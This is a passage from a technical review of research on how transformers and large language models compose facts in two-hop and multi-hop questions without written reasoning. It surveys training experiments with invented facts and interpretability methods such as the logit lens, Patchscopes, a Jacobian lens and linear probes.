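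They argue that the model fails on isolated facts because its upper layers store copies only of facts used as second hops in training. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tested this by removing selected facts from the second-hop position while leaving them elsewhere in the training data. The model then failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops. It could still use isolated facts as first hops, which fits the explanation because first hops rely on the lower layers. However, Johnston and colleagues found no generalisation when they excluded facts from either position, and the order of the layers does not explain their result for first hops.

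Later work traces the failure to how the model represents the bridge entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* finds that the lower layers form it correctly even in questions the model gets wrong, but the upper layers have learned to turn it into an output instead of looking up another fact about it. A training method that lets the model reuse the same circuitry for both hops improved results substantially. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, adding trivial training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. Without them, a model can use unrelated features to represent Robert as an answer and Robert as the subject of a new fact. Adding the examples let models combine isolated facts in the artificial tasks, so the failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers.

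### Adding facts to a trained model

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to pretrained language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*). Their data consist of 693 triplets, such as Russ, his wife Hay, and her birthplace, Showing. The fine-tuning data included both the single facts and the composed question, with and without written reasoning, for 450 triplets, and only the single facts for the other 243. Each question appeared in 30 paraphrases.

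The four models, which included Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they answered questions about the 243 held-out triplets no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss for two of the models, and it was almost the same on the correct answers as on randomly shuffled ones.

These triplets are isolated facts in the sense of the table above, so the result matches what Wang and colleagues saw in small transformers. The training data also did little to encourage composition, because each birthplace occurred in only one composition, so storing a second copy of it would not have saved any storage overall.

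Balesni and colleagues then tried to force the facts into the right order by training the first hops only in layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second hops only in layers 12 to 24. This didn't help, and neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity. If the order of the facts had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly even without this intervention, because randomly placed facts would be in the right order half the time.

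But the models could often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. The real fact had probably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including some that required it as a second hop. Fine-tuning may not have stored the invented facts in a form that a second hop can use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to produce, whereas a second hop needs an entity to look up. It also reports that facts stored in the form a second hop needs compose more often than the model's own knowledge.

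A model that composes facts can still score low on two-hop questions. Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Atoms, Not Knowledge*, wrote invented facts into a lookup table attached to a small language model. The model recalled 47% of first hops and 54% of second hops, and answered 26% of composed questions correctly. They conclude that the facts do not compose, because 26% is no more than the product of the two rates. But a model that performed the two hops in turn should also score the product. The model also gave one of the stored answers to 15% of questions with mismatched subjects, so some of the 26% may be luck.

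### Longer chains and deeper models

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the design to three and four hops. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 500 invented people with 20 relations each, and varied how many composed questions the training set contained. The table gives the smallest set they tried that produced at least 80% accuracy on unseen questions.

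| Hops | Possible questions | Questions in training | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The amount of training data needed rises about tenfold with each hop. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, although three chain lengths are weak evidence for a curve. The model's accuracy on four-hop questions was 6.3% when it was trained on 1 million of them and 100% when it was trained on 2 million. It had never seen seven-eighths of the possible questions, so it cannot have memorised their answers.

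The number of training questions needed depends mainly on the number of relation combinations, not on the number of facts in a chain. When all four-hop questions shared the same first relation and the same second relation, 20,000 training questions were enough. The order of training also matters. Models that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop, then four-hop needed only 100,000 four-hop questions to reach perfect accuracy.

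A chain also needs more layers as it gets longer. Using patching, Yao and colleagues found that the first bridge entity affected the answer mainly in layer 1, the next one in layers 2 and 3, and later ones deeper still. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, so the hops cannot all happen in the same layer. They confirmed this by training shallower models on a smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations:

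| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

They also prove that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L has to grow in proportion to the number of hops k:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here d is the width of the model's vectors, p the number of bits per entry and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof uses word order. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer? Answer:", all the relations come before the name, so a model that reads from left to right processes them without access to the name. Only four token positions remain from the name onwards. At each of these, every head in each of the L layers can bring in one vector of information about the relations, or pd bits, so the total is at most 4LpdH bits.

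The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the name, so the same bits have to produce the right answer for every person and must therefore identify the whole composed function. Yao and colleagues choose two relations that make this require many bits. One moves everybody one place around a ring, and the other removes whoever stands at a particular place. Different sequences of these relations remove different people, so there are at least (3/2)ᵏ distinct functions. Telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LpdH ≥ k/2, which gives the bound.

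The bound is extremely loose for real models. For a GPT-2 model with 768 dimensions, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, it requires only one layer per 1.2 million hops. It shows that depth must eventually grow with the number of hops if the rest of the model stays the same size. The layer-by-layer lookup explains why four hops took four or five layers, which the bound does not.

### People who never appear in a composition

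Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. The training text included short biographies of everyone, but it stated composed facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, only for people in an exposed group. People in the held-out group never appeared in a composed fact, even as someone else's friend. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed group and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group.

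The experiments used nine training formats, which differed in whether they stated the composed facts in sentences or as structured triples, and in whether they named the bridge entity.

| Model and format of composed facts | Exposed, two hops | Held out, one hop | Held out, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentences naming the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| GPT-2, sentences omitting the bridge | 54% | 75% | 1% |
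| GPT-2, triples omitting the bridge | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| GPT-2, sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| Llama-style model, triples omitting the bridge | 77% | 99% | 1% |

No format raised two-hop accuracy for held-out people above 2%. Forgetting may partly explain this in some GPT-2 runs, since in one case the model recalled only 40% of the single facts. But the Llama-style model recalled 99% of the single facts about held-out people and still answered only 1% of the composed questions correctly.

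The scores for exposed people are harder to interpret. The pretraining text stated composed facts about them, so a model could have stored each answer as a single fact. Two other results suggest this. Text that named the bridge entity, and so spelled out both steps, did not help on its own, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations specific to each person instead of a reusable way to compose, but they did not examine the activations to check this. If they are right, the results for exposed people come close to what the hypothesis about frequent inferences describes, because the models stored compositions that the text had stated.

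### A memorised table against a composing model

An intervention can distinguish stored answers from composed ones more directly. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, trained small models that combine attention with recurrent layers. The prompt contained chains, such as Anna → Oslo → Norway and Ben → Rome → Italy, and the model had to name the end of Anna's chain. One model saw the same table of chains throughout training. Another saw constantly changing chains and learned to give both the intermediate value and the endpoint.

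To test whether a model uses the intermediate value, the researchers replace it. They first measure the margin, which is the model's score for Norway minus its score for Italy. Then they run a second prompt in which the first links are swapped, so that Anna leads to Rome. They copy the activation at the question's position, after the first retrieval, from this run into the original one. The original prompt still links Rome to Italy, so a model that continues from the intermediate value will now favour Italy, while a model that goes straight from Anna to Norway will not change its answer.

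swap Δ = margin before the swap − margin after it

| | Fixed table | Composing model |
|---|---|---|
| First hop alone | 97% | 100% |
| Two hops, chains from the table | 100% | 100% |
| Two hops, unseen chains | 49% | 98% |
| Swap Δ | 0.00 | 19.15 |

For unseen chains, the model chose between two candidates, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The margin is the difference between two logits, the scores a model converts to probabilities, so a change of 19.15 shifts the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 200 million. In the composing model, the copied activation redirected the answer to the other chain's endpoint in 91% of cases. Copying activations from the positions of the first links did so in 0.4%.

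Both models score 100% on the table, so testing them only on familiar questions could not distinguish them. The model with the fixed table had the chains in its prompt but still mapped the name to a stored endpoint.

Besides repetition, the two models differed in architecture and training. The composing model had two stages of retrieval instead of one, and its training rewarded the correct intermediate value. On four related tasks with invented rules, two-stage models trained only on final answers scored between 46% and 50%, while models with the same architecture scored about 99% when they were also trained on the intermediate step. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and compared a repeated table of 32 chains with changing ones. The repeated table led to worse results on unseen chains and a weaker training signal reaching the reusable route.

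They explain the weaker signal with a simple model of learning. Let r be the part of an answer that the composing route does not yet get right, m a correction stored for that one example, and μ the cost of storing it. For each example, training minimises

½(r − m)² + ½μm²

The minimum is at m = r/(1 + μ), which leaves an error of μr/(1 + μ) for the composing route to learn from. If μ is 0.1, the stored correction removes 91% of the error, so the composing route receives only 9% of the signal it would otherwise get.

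Cheng and colleagues do not vary how often an example occurs, but the formula extends to that case. If an example occurs n times and the penalty for storing it stays the same, its total signal to the composing route is nμr/(n + μ), which can never exceed μr. With μ at 0.1, 100 repetitions of one chain contribute only about 10% more than a single occurrence, whereas 100 different chains contribute 100 times as much as a single occurrence. On this account, a model learns to compose from varied examples, because repeating one example mostly teaches it that example's answer.

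### How much exposure turns a composition into a stored answer

The effect of frequency depends on what is repeated. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* reports that the more often a fact appears as a second hop in training, the sooner the model learns to answer new questions that use it in that position. Repeating single facts can also make them easier to use. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise 100 invented facts about authors in a meaningless format, then fine-tuned it on ordinary questions about half of them. Accuracy on new phrasings was 35% when the model had seen each fact three times before fine-tuning, and 98% when it had seen each 20 times.

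None of these experiments repeated some composed answers more often than others to test when the model began to recall them, so they don't show how many repetitions a model needs to store one. The identity-bridge paper reports signs of similar shortcuts in large language models without explicit two-hop training, so a model may store a composed answer that never appeared in its training text.

It is also unclear whether a model keeps a stored answer once it can compose facts. Wang and colleagues ran patching experiments on 300 compositions from the training set, whose answers the model had apparently memorised early on. By the end of training, these answers depended on the bridge entity, so the model was using the step-by-step route even for compositions that the text stated. However, no composition was deliberately made more common than the rest, and weight decay penalised extra storage.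 A model might still store an answer separately if it occurred a thousand times as often. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, a shortcut from Dallas to Austin coexists with the path through Texas.

Researchers could settle this by applying the swap measure to a model trained on compositions of widely varying frequency. If the model stores answers to common compositions, the effect of a swap should shrink as frequency rises. An intermediate effect would suggest that the model uses both a stored answer and step-by-step inference for the same question.

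### From small models to large ones

Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would not change their result, because it would lack the same training signal. Their baseline models scored about 1% on two hops for held-out people at every size from 124 million to 774 million parameters. Yet the largest current models answer many composed questions whose answers are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as Greenblatt's questions about atomic numbers and Nobel prizes. These findings are compatible if ordinary text uses well-known facts in enough different compositions to make them available as second hops. Karmim and colleagues also leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could have the same effect.

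It is unclear to what extent ordinary text encourages composition. Cheng and colleagues searched 800 passages of web text for chains that a model could complete only by retrieving information from the passage twice in succession. They found none after excluding repeated phrases and other shortcuts. The sample was small, and the search covered only chains within a passage, not facts stored in a model's weights.

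Some results from small models do seem to carry over to large ones. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-layer model jumped abruptly from guessing to 100% accuracy when the premises were given in the prompt, and its tests suggest that large models use similar mechanisms. Balesni and colleagues caution that if they had tested only pairs of invented facts, they might have concluded that language models cannot compose facts internally at all. The question about Kevin's favourite language shows that this conclusion would have been wrong. A failure in a small or freshly fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence about how a large model handles facts that appeared in thousands of contexts in its training data.

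## Reading the intermediate answer from hidden states

Training a large model from scratch on invented facts is rarely practical, but anyone with access to a model's activations can inspect them while it answers a question. If the model gets from Dallas to Austin step by step, information about Texas has to appear in the residual stream before the answer does. Several methods translate an activation vector into words, so researchers can check whether "Texas" is among them.

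### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the final matrix that normally scores every token after the last layer and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

scoreₜ(ℓ) = wₜ · norm(r(ℓ))

Here r(ℓ) is the vector at layer ℓ, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its final matrix, and wₜ is that matrix's vector for token t. A researcher runs the prompt, saves r(ℓ) at one token position, computes a score for every token and sorts the tokens by score. The top tokens are those to which the model would assign the highest probability if it skipped its remaining layers.

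Scores from different layers are hard to compare, so researchers often use a word's rank by score instead. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by that rank. It is 1 if "Texas" comes first, 0.5 if second, 0.1 if tenth, and almost zero if thousands of places down.

The lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as it does at the output. This is reasonable for the last layers, because each layer adds to a running sum, but less reasonable for earlier layers. If a model represents Texas in its early layers with a direction unlike the output direction for the word "Texas", the lens won't detect it.

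Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, applied the lens to all 40 layers of Llama 2 13B as it answered a question about a banana. The prompt asked for the first letter of the banana's colour and ended with "The first letter is". In the middle layers the scores of colour names rose, although a colour name would not make sense as the next word. From around layer 30 until the model gave its answer, the scores of colour names fell and those of letters rose. This suggests that the model works out "yellow" as a step towards "Y". But text about bananas often mentions yellow, so the model might represent the colour whatever the question is, without using it to find the letter.

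### Where the bridge entity appears and where it doesn't

Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the lens to 18 two-hop tasks to find out whether models always pass through the bridge entity.

| First hop | Second hop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word to its antonym | Translate into Spanish, German or French | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Book, song or film to its author, artist or director | Birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
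| Landmark or park to its country | Capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Person to their university | Founding year or founder | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin |
| Product to its company | Chief executive or headquarters | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Add 10, add 100, take the remainder modulo 20, or turn a number word into digits | Double it | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
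| Remove the last letter of a word | Reverse it | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Rotate a colour's hue by 120° | Name the new colour | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray |

The researchers used prompts that don't name the relations, so that the wording would not push the model towards resolving the hops one after another. The model has to infer the task from the solved examples.

The analysis focused on the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters and included only the items for which the model answered every hop and the composed question correctly. If the model did not know who directed a film, the director's absence from its activations would mean little. Six tasks had fewer than ten usable items and were excluded, which left 12 tasks.

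At each layer, they recorded the best reciprocal rank that the bridge entity reached at any token position from the item to the end of the prompt, and they used the highest value over all layers as a score for step-by-step processing. Some tasks can be done in either order, and for these either intermediate word counted. For example, a model can get from "bogus" to "auténtico" by finding the antonym first or by translating first.

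The earlier contrast between the antonym and film tasks also held for individual items. The lens detected an intermediate word in nearly every antonym item, but detected the director in almost none of the film items. Even tasks of the same form could differ, since whether an intermediate number appeared depended on whether the task added 10 or 100 before doubling. Across all items, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so most seemed to belong clearly to one group or the other. In four other models, this figure was between 77% and 85%.

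The scoring method exaggerates this split. A score of at least 0.5 means that the bridge entity ranked first or second, and a score below 0.1 means that it ranked eleventh or lower, so only ranks 3 to 10 fall in between. Ranking eleventh in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens is still a strong signal, but it counts towards the low extreme.

Failing to find the director's name with the lens also doesn't prove that the model took the direct route. The lens scores single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick searched for the first token of each name, which for Martin Scorsese would be something like "Martin". A model could represent Scorsese without favouring a first name that many people share. Antonyms are often single tokens that carry the whole meaning, so the contrast between the two tasks may arise partly because the lens can detect antonyms more easily than names.

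To test whether models use the intermediate answers found with the lens, the researchers patched activations between tasks with the same first hop. They took the activation where an intermediate word was strongest in a German antonym prompt and inserted it into a Spanish prompt about a different word. The original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish word for the new antonym rose by 0.20. The score of the German word for the new antonym rose by 0.24, so the activation also carried the German answer or the instruction to produce German. Effects were smaller in the company tasks, but within those tasks they were larger for items with a readable bridge entity than for items without one.

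This supports the division into two routes. However, the researchers inserted each activation at a single typical depth and position, so the insertion might have no effect on an item whose bridge entity is represented elsewhere or in another form.

The route is also a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. Accuracy was only weakly related to the score across tasks (r² = 0.22), and the lens often found the bridge entity in items that the model got wrong.

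### A single shift for a whole task

Khandelwal and Pavlick then asked why some tasks show a bridge entity and others don't. For every task, they fitted one vector b that should lead from any input to its answer:

w(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + b

Here e(x) is the average of the input tokens' embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer, and w(g(f(x))) is the output vector for the first token of the answer. The least-squares estimate of b is the average of w(g(f(x))) − e(x) over the training examples. b was fitted on 100 examples per task, and the rest were used to measure how closely e(x) + b pointed in the direction of the correct answer.

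The bridge entity appeared less often in tasks that this single shift fitted better. The quality of the fit accounted for 65% of the variation between tasks in the step-by-step score (r² = 0.65), and the average r² across five models was 0.66.

A direct route of this kind does not need a separate feature for each inference, because the model could apply the same shift to every film and the differences between the films' embeddings would produce different years.

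The correlation covers only 12 tasks, and a good fit may have a simpler cause. Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194", which gives only the decade. The output vectors of such tokens probably point in similar directions, and a shift toward "some decade of the twentieth century" would then fit every film well. A shift fitted to the second hop alone, from director to birth year, predicted the route nearly as well as one fitted to the whole composition (r² = 0.51), while a shift fitted to the first hop predicted almost nothing (0.02). The second hop and the whole composition have the same answers, so the type of answer may matter more than the composed relation.

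The result also depends on the method used to read the hidden states. When Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis by inserting the activation into a prompt of repeated tokens and letting the model continue, the correlation fell to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at finding these intermediate words.

They propose that a model directly handles the relations that are well represented after pretraining and composes the rest. This is close to the hypothesis about frequent inferences, but they did not measure how often any of the relations occurred in the training text.

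### Late hops and conflicting signals

Models often find the bridge entity but still fail on many composed questions. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an early explanation in *Hopping Too Late*, based on when each entity becomes readable. They asked six models from the Llama and Pythia families questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer".

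Patchscopes uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. Researchers write a second prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with "x". They replace the activation at "x" with the one they want to read, and the model continues the text. If the model then describes John Lennon, they conclude that the activation encoded him. Unlike the logit lens, this method can recover a whole name.

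The researchers looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives results for questions the models answered correctly, including the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity readable | First at layer | Answer readable | First at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
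| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

The bridge entity came before the answer on average, as expected if the models take the step-by-step route. The answer columns show that Patchscopes failed to find the answer in 14% to 29% of cases, even though the models were about to give it and the information must therefore have been at the last position by the final layer. Patchscopes probably misses bridge entities at least as often, since the model never has to output them.

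Biran and colleagues suggest that a model fails when it resolves the bridge entity so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact it needs next. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered incorrectly and at layer 8.9 when it answered correctly. But in Llama 2 13B and the smaller Pythia model, it appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly, so timing alone cannot explain the failures.

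To test their explanation, they took an activation from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier one and ran the rest of the model again. This back-patching, which lets earlier layers process the later activation, corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and position. However, a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck.

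Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, partly agree with this explanation but put more weight on competition between answers. They used a different word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model reads from left to right, so its processing at "mother" cannot take "spouse" into account. At that point it prepares to output "Maria", as it would for "Mozart's mother is". When the last position later draws on this information, it receives a strong signal to output "Maria" along with what it needs to find her husband, Leopold.

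In 568 such questions about people, Llama 2 7B favoured the correct answer in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it applied the second relation to the first person, for example by naming Mozart's own spouse. Yu and colleagues traced the wrong answers to information that the last position picked up from "mother" around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers used this information to raise the score of "Leopold", but they raised "Maria" more, so on this account the second hop happens but is too weak to produce the correct answer.

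They then added a component that lets layer 6 read activations from later layers of a first pass, and trained only this component. In the Mozart example, it copied information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position, so the model could use its lookup layers again. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Three other models showed similar gains, and Yu and colleagues later reported gains in a fifth. The baseline models did not have this additional training, so part of the improvement may come from training on this kind of question.

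### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Both explanations assume that the model needs the bridge entity before it can find the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. They compared the layer at which the first bridge entity became readable at the starting entity's position with the layer at which the answer became readable at the last token.

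For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, which is the expected order. For four-hop questions the order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Among individual questions where both entities were readable, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

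Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many entities associated with the question's words, including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. A model could then favour the right answer before it has worked through the intermediate steps. Similarly, in the case of Scarlett Johansson and the United States, an association between the first entity and the answer may be enough to produce the answer.

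But an early readable answer may come from the readout itself. Patchscopes passes the inserted activation through further layers of the model, and those layers can retrieve facts. An activation that contains only "Texas" and "capital" might produce "Austin", although the original run had not yet computed it. Liu and colleagues also warn that activations from early layers can produce random text, in which common answers such as countries appear by chance. When they filtered out text that had little to do with the question, the order in Llama 3 stayed the same, but the gap at four hops shrank from 1.4 layers to as little as 0.2. In GPT-J, the four-hop answer appeared well after the first bridge entity even without filtering.

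Replacing activations with noisy versions tested whether these early signals affect the output. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the starting entity did. In Llama 3, which answered far more of the questions correctly, the last tokens mattered much less than the starting entity. So Llama 3 may recall the answer early without relying on it much.

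### Several candidates at once

The bridge entity can also be several words at once. In the banana example, Shalev and colleagues saw the scores of several colours rise together. They suggest that the first hop produces several candidates, such as yellow, brown and green, and that the second hop acts on all of them simultaneously.

Their main test used 6,547 questions about the countries where celebrities were born, for example about the capital or the calling code. They read the scores of 117 countries from a middle layer into a list A₁ and the scores of all possible answers from the last layer into a list A₂. They then fitted one matrix Q for each type of question:

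A₂ ≈ Q · A₁

Q depends on the second relation but not on the celebrity. From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. For the first digit of a calling code in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%. On average, the country scores were also more informative about the final scores than the answers' own scores were at the same layers.

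Shalev and colleagues then asked the models about 100 invented people, whose birthplaces the models could not have learned. The matrices fitted on real celebrities still explained over 30% of the variation, so the link between countries and answers does not depend on having learned about the person. If a model ranks several countries as possible birthplaces, it ranks their capitals in a similar order.

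The researchers did not change any activations, so they cannot rule out that a name activates a country and its capital separately. If they are right, though, looking for one correct bridge entity is too narrow a test. A model could reach the right answer from several weak candidates even when the correct bridge entity ranks too low to count. A measure based on reciprocal rank would then classify the route as direct.

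### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because it assumes that directions keep their meaning throughout the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a readout that replaces this assumption with a measurement. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in each number of one vector affect each number of another. The researchers computed it between a vector in layer ℓ at position p and the last layer's vector at the same or a later position p′, and averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

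J(ℓ) = average of ∂r(last, p′) / ∂r(ℓ, p)

The Jacobian lens converts an activation with this matrix before it applies the usual output step:

scoreₜ(ℓ) = wₜ · norm(J(ℓ) r(ℓ))

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The Jacobian lens also takes later positions into account, so a word can score highly if the model might output it at some point, even if not next. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the word's use in a particular context. The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it tends to skip the intermediate steps.

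Researchers applied the lens to Anthropic's Claude models. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's list about 71% of the way through the model, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49.

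To test whether the model uses such words, the researchers exchanged them. Each word has its own direction in the lens, and they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contained:

r′ = r + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺r

V holds the two directions, c contains the two amounts, and σ swaps them. V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, extracts the amounts from r. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-hop questions, swapping the bridge entity made the matching new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

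Swapping the bridge entities took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the bridge entity before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", which would have let the swap work without any second hop.

The lens captures only a small part of what a model represents, since its directions for individual words accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, beyond what random directions would explain. But this part has a large effect on the answers to two-hop questions. The researchers built a second representation of each bridge entity without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same entity, and split it into the part the lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part, which made up 10% to 15% of the variation, changed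 the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the captured part fixed.

### Removing the readable words

If a model needs these representations to chain facts, removing them should hurt its performance on two-hop questions more than on tasks it can do in one step. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions from Sonnet 4.5 at every token position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to output next, so that they would not simply delete the answer.

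In the strongest version, two-hop accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero. The model also became much worse at solving analogies, decoding simple ciphers, translating and writing sonnets, scoring well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. But it classified sentiment, judged grammar, extracted answers from a passage and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

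The researchers describe this as a contrast between flexible and automatic tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance which tasks are which. Recalling a fact to choose from a list of options still worked after the removal, while answering open trivia questions did not, though many of those questions need only one fact. The researchers also suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that do not need these representations, but then the contrast would be true by definition.

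A more controlled experiment kept the information the same and varied the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while the model read the question. When they asked which language the passage was in, it answered French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all the tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

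A model can also use an intermediate value that the lens cannot read. Given text with lines of similar length, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of line length, but the lens found no numbers while it did so. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and the lens found numbers at 20 positions in the same kind of text. This is the clearest evidence that failing to read an intermediate value does not prove the model took a direct route to its answer.

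The researchers compare the readable representations to a global workspace. In this proposal from neuroscience, the brain broadcasts a few contents to many specialised processes, while well-practised operations run in their own circuits. Some results fit with broadcasting. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about capital, language and continent, so these questions share one representation of the country. Of 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the matching answer, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

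The idea that practised operations have their own circuits is close to the hypothesis that frequent inferences get dedicated features, but the researchers compared types of task, not common and rare inferences of the same type. The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it would have no separate direction for a feature that represents the step from Dallas to Austin. If a model answered a familiar two-hop question through such a feature, swapping the bridge entity should not change the answer. This could explain some of the 30% of swaps that failed in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But in the tests with countries and numbers, swaps also tended to fail when the lens direction was weakly active before the swap, which could equally mean that the model represented the entity in a form the lens does not capture.

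## Trained probes and what they can prove

The logit lens finds a bridge entity only if the model represents it much as it would represent the corresponding output word. A trained probe doesn't need this similarity. Researchers give it many activations, each labelled with the property they are looking for, and it learns which direction goes with each label. It could find Martin Scorsese in an activation that doesn't favour the token "Martin". But a probe can also get answers right because of something it learned from its labels, so a high score may be due more to the probe's training than to what the model represents.

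### How a linear probe works

To look for the bridge entity in questions like the one about Dallas, a researcher runs the model on prompts about many cities, saves the activation h at one layer and token position, and labels it with the correct state. The model's weights stay fixed. The probe gives each label k a probability:

P(k | h) = exp(aₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Here aₖ is the direction the probe learns for label k, and bₖ is an offset. Training adjusts both to make the correct labels more probable, and the researcher then measures accuracy on activations not used in training. With 50 states and 4,000 numbers per activation, the probe has about 200,000 adjustable numbers.

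Researchers can use the same method to look for a relation, with labels such as "capital of" and "governor of", or for the composed answer, with labels such as "Austin" and "Columbus".

Yao and colleagues applied linear probes to their transformer trained on four-hop questions about invented people. They trained a probe for each hop on 80% of 3,000 questions and tested it on the rest. Guessing among 100 people would give 1% accuracy. The probes could consistently recover the entities for all four hops only at the last position before the answer.

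This split left the same people in both parts of the data. With 100 starting people and 20 relations, there are only 2,000 possible first hops, so about 70% of the test questions would share theirs with a training question. A probe could improve its accuracy by memorising these shared hops. But a probe at the position of the person's name would have had a similar opportunity, because the model has already read all the relations by then, and accuracy there was low.

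### How a probe can do the last hop itself

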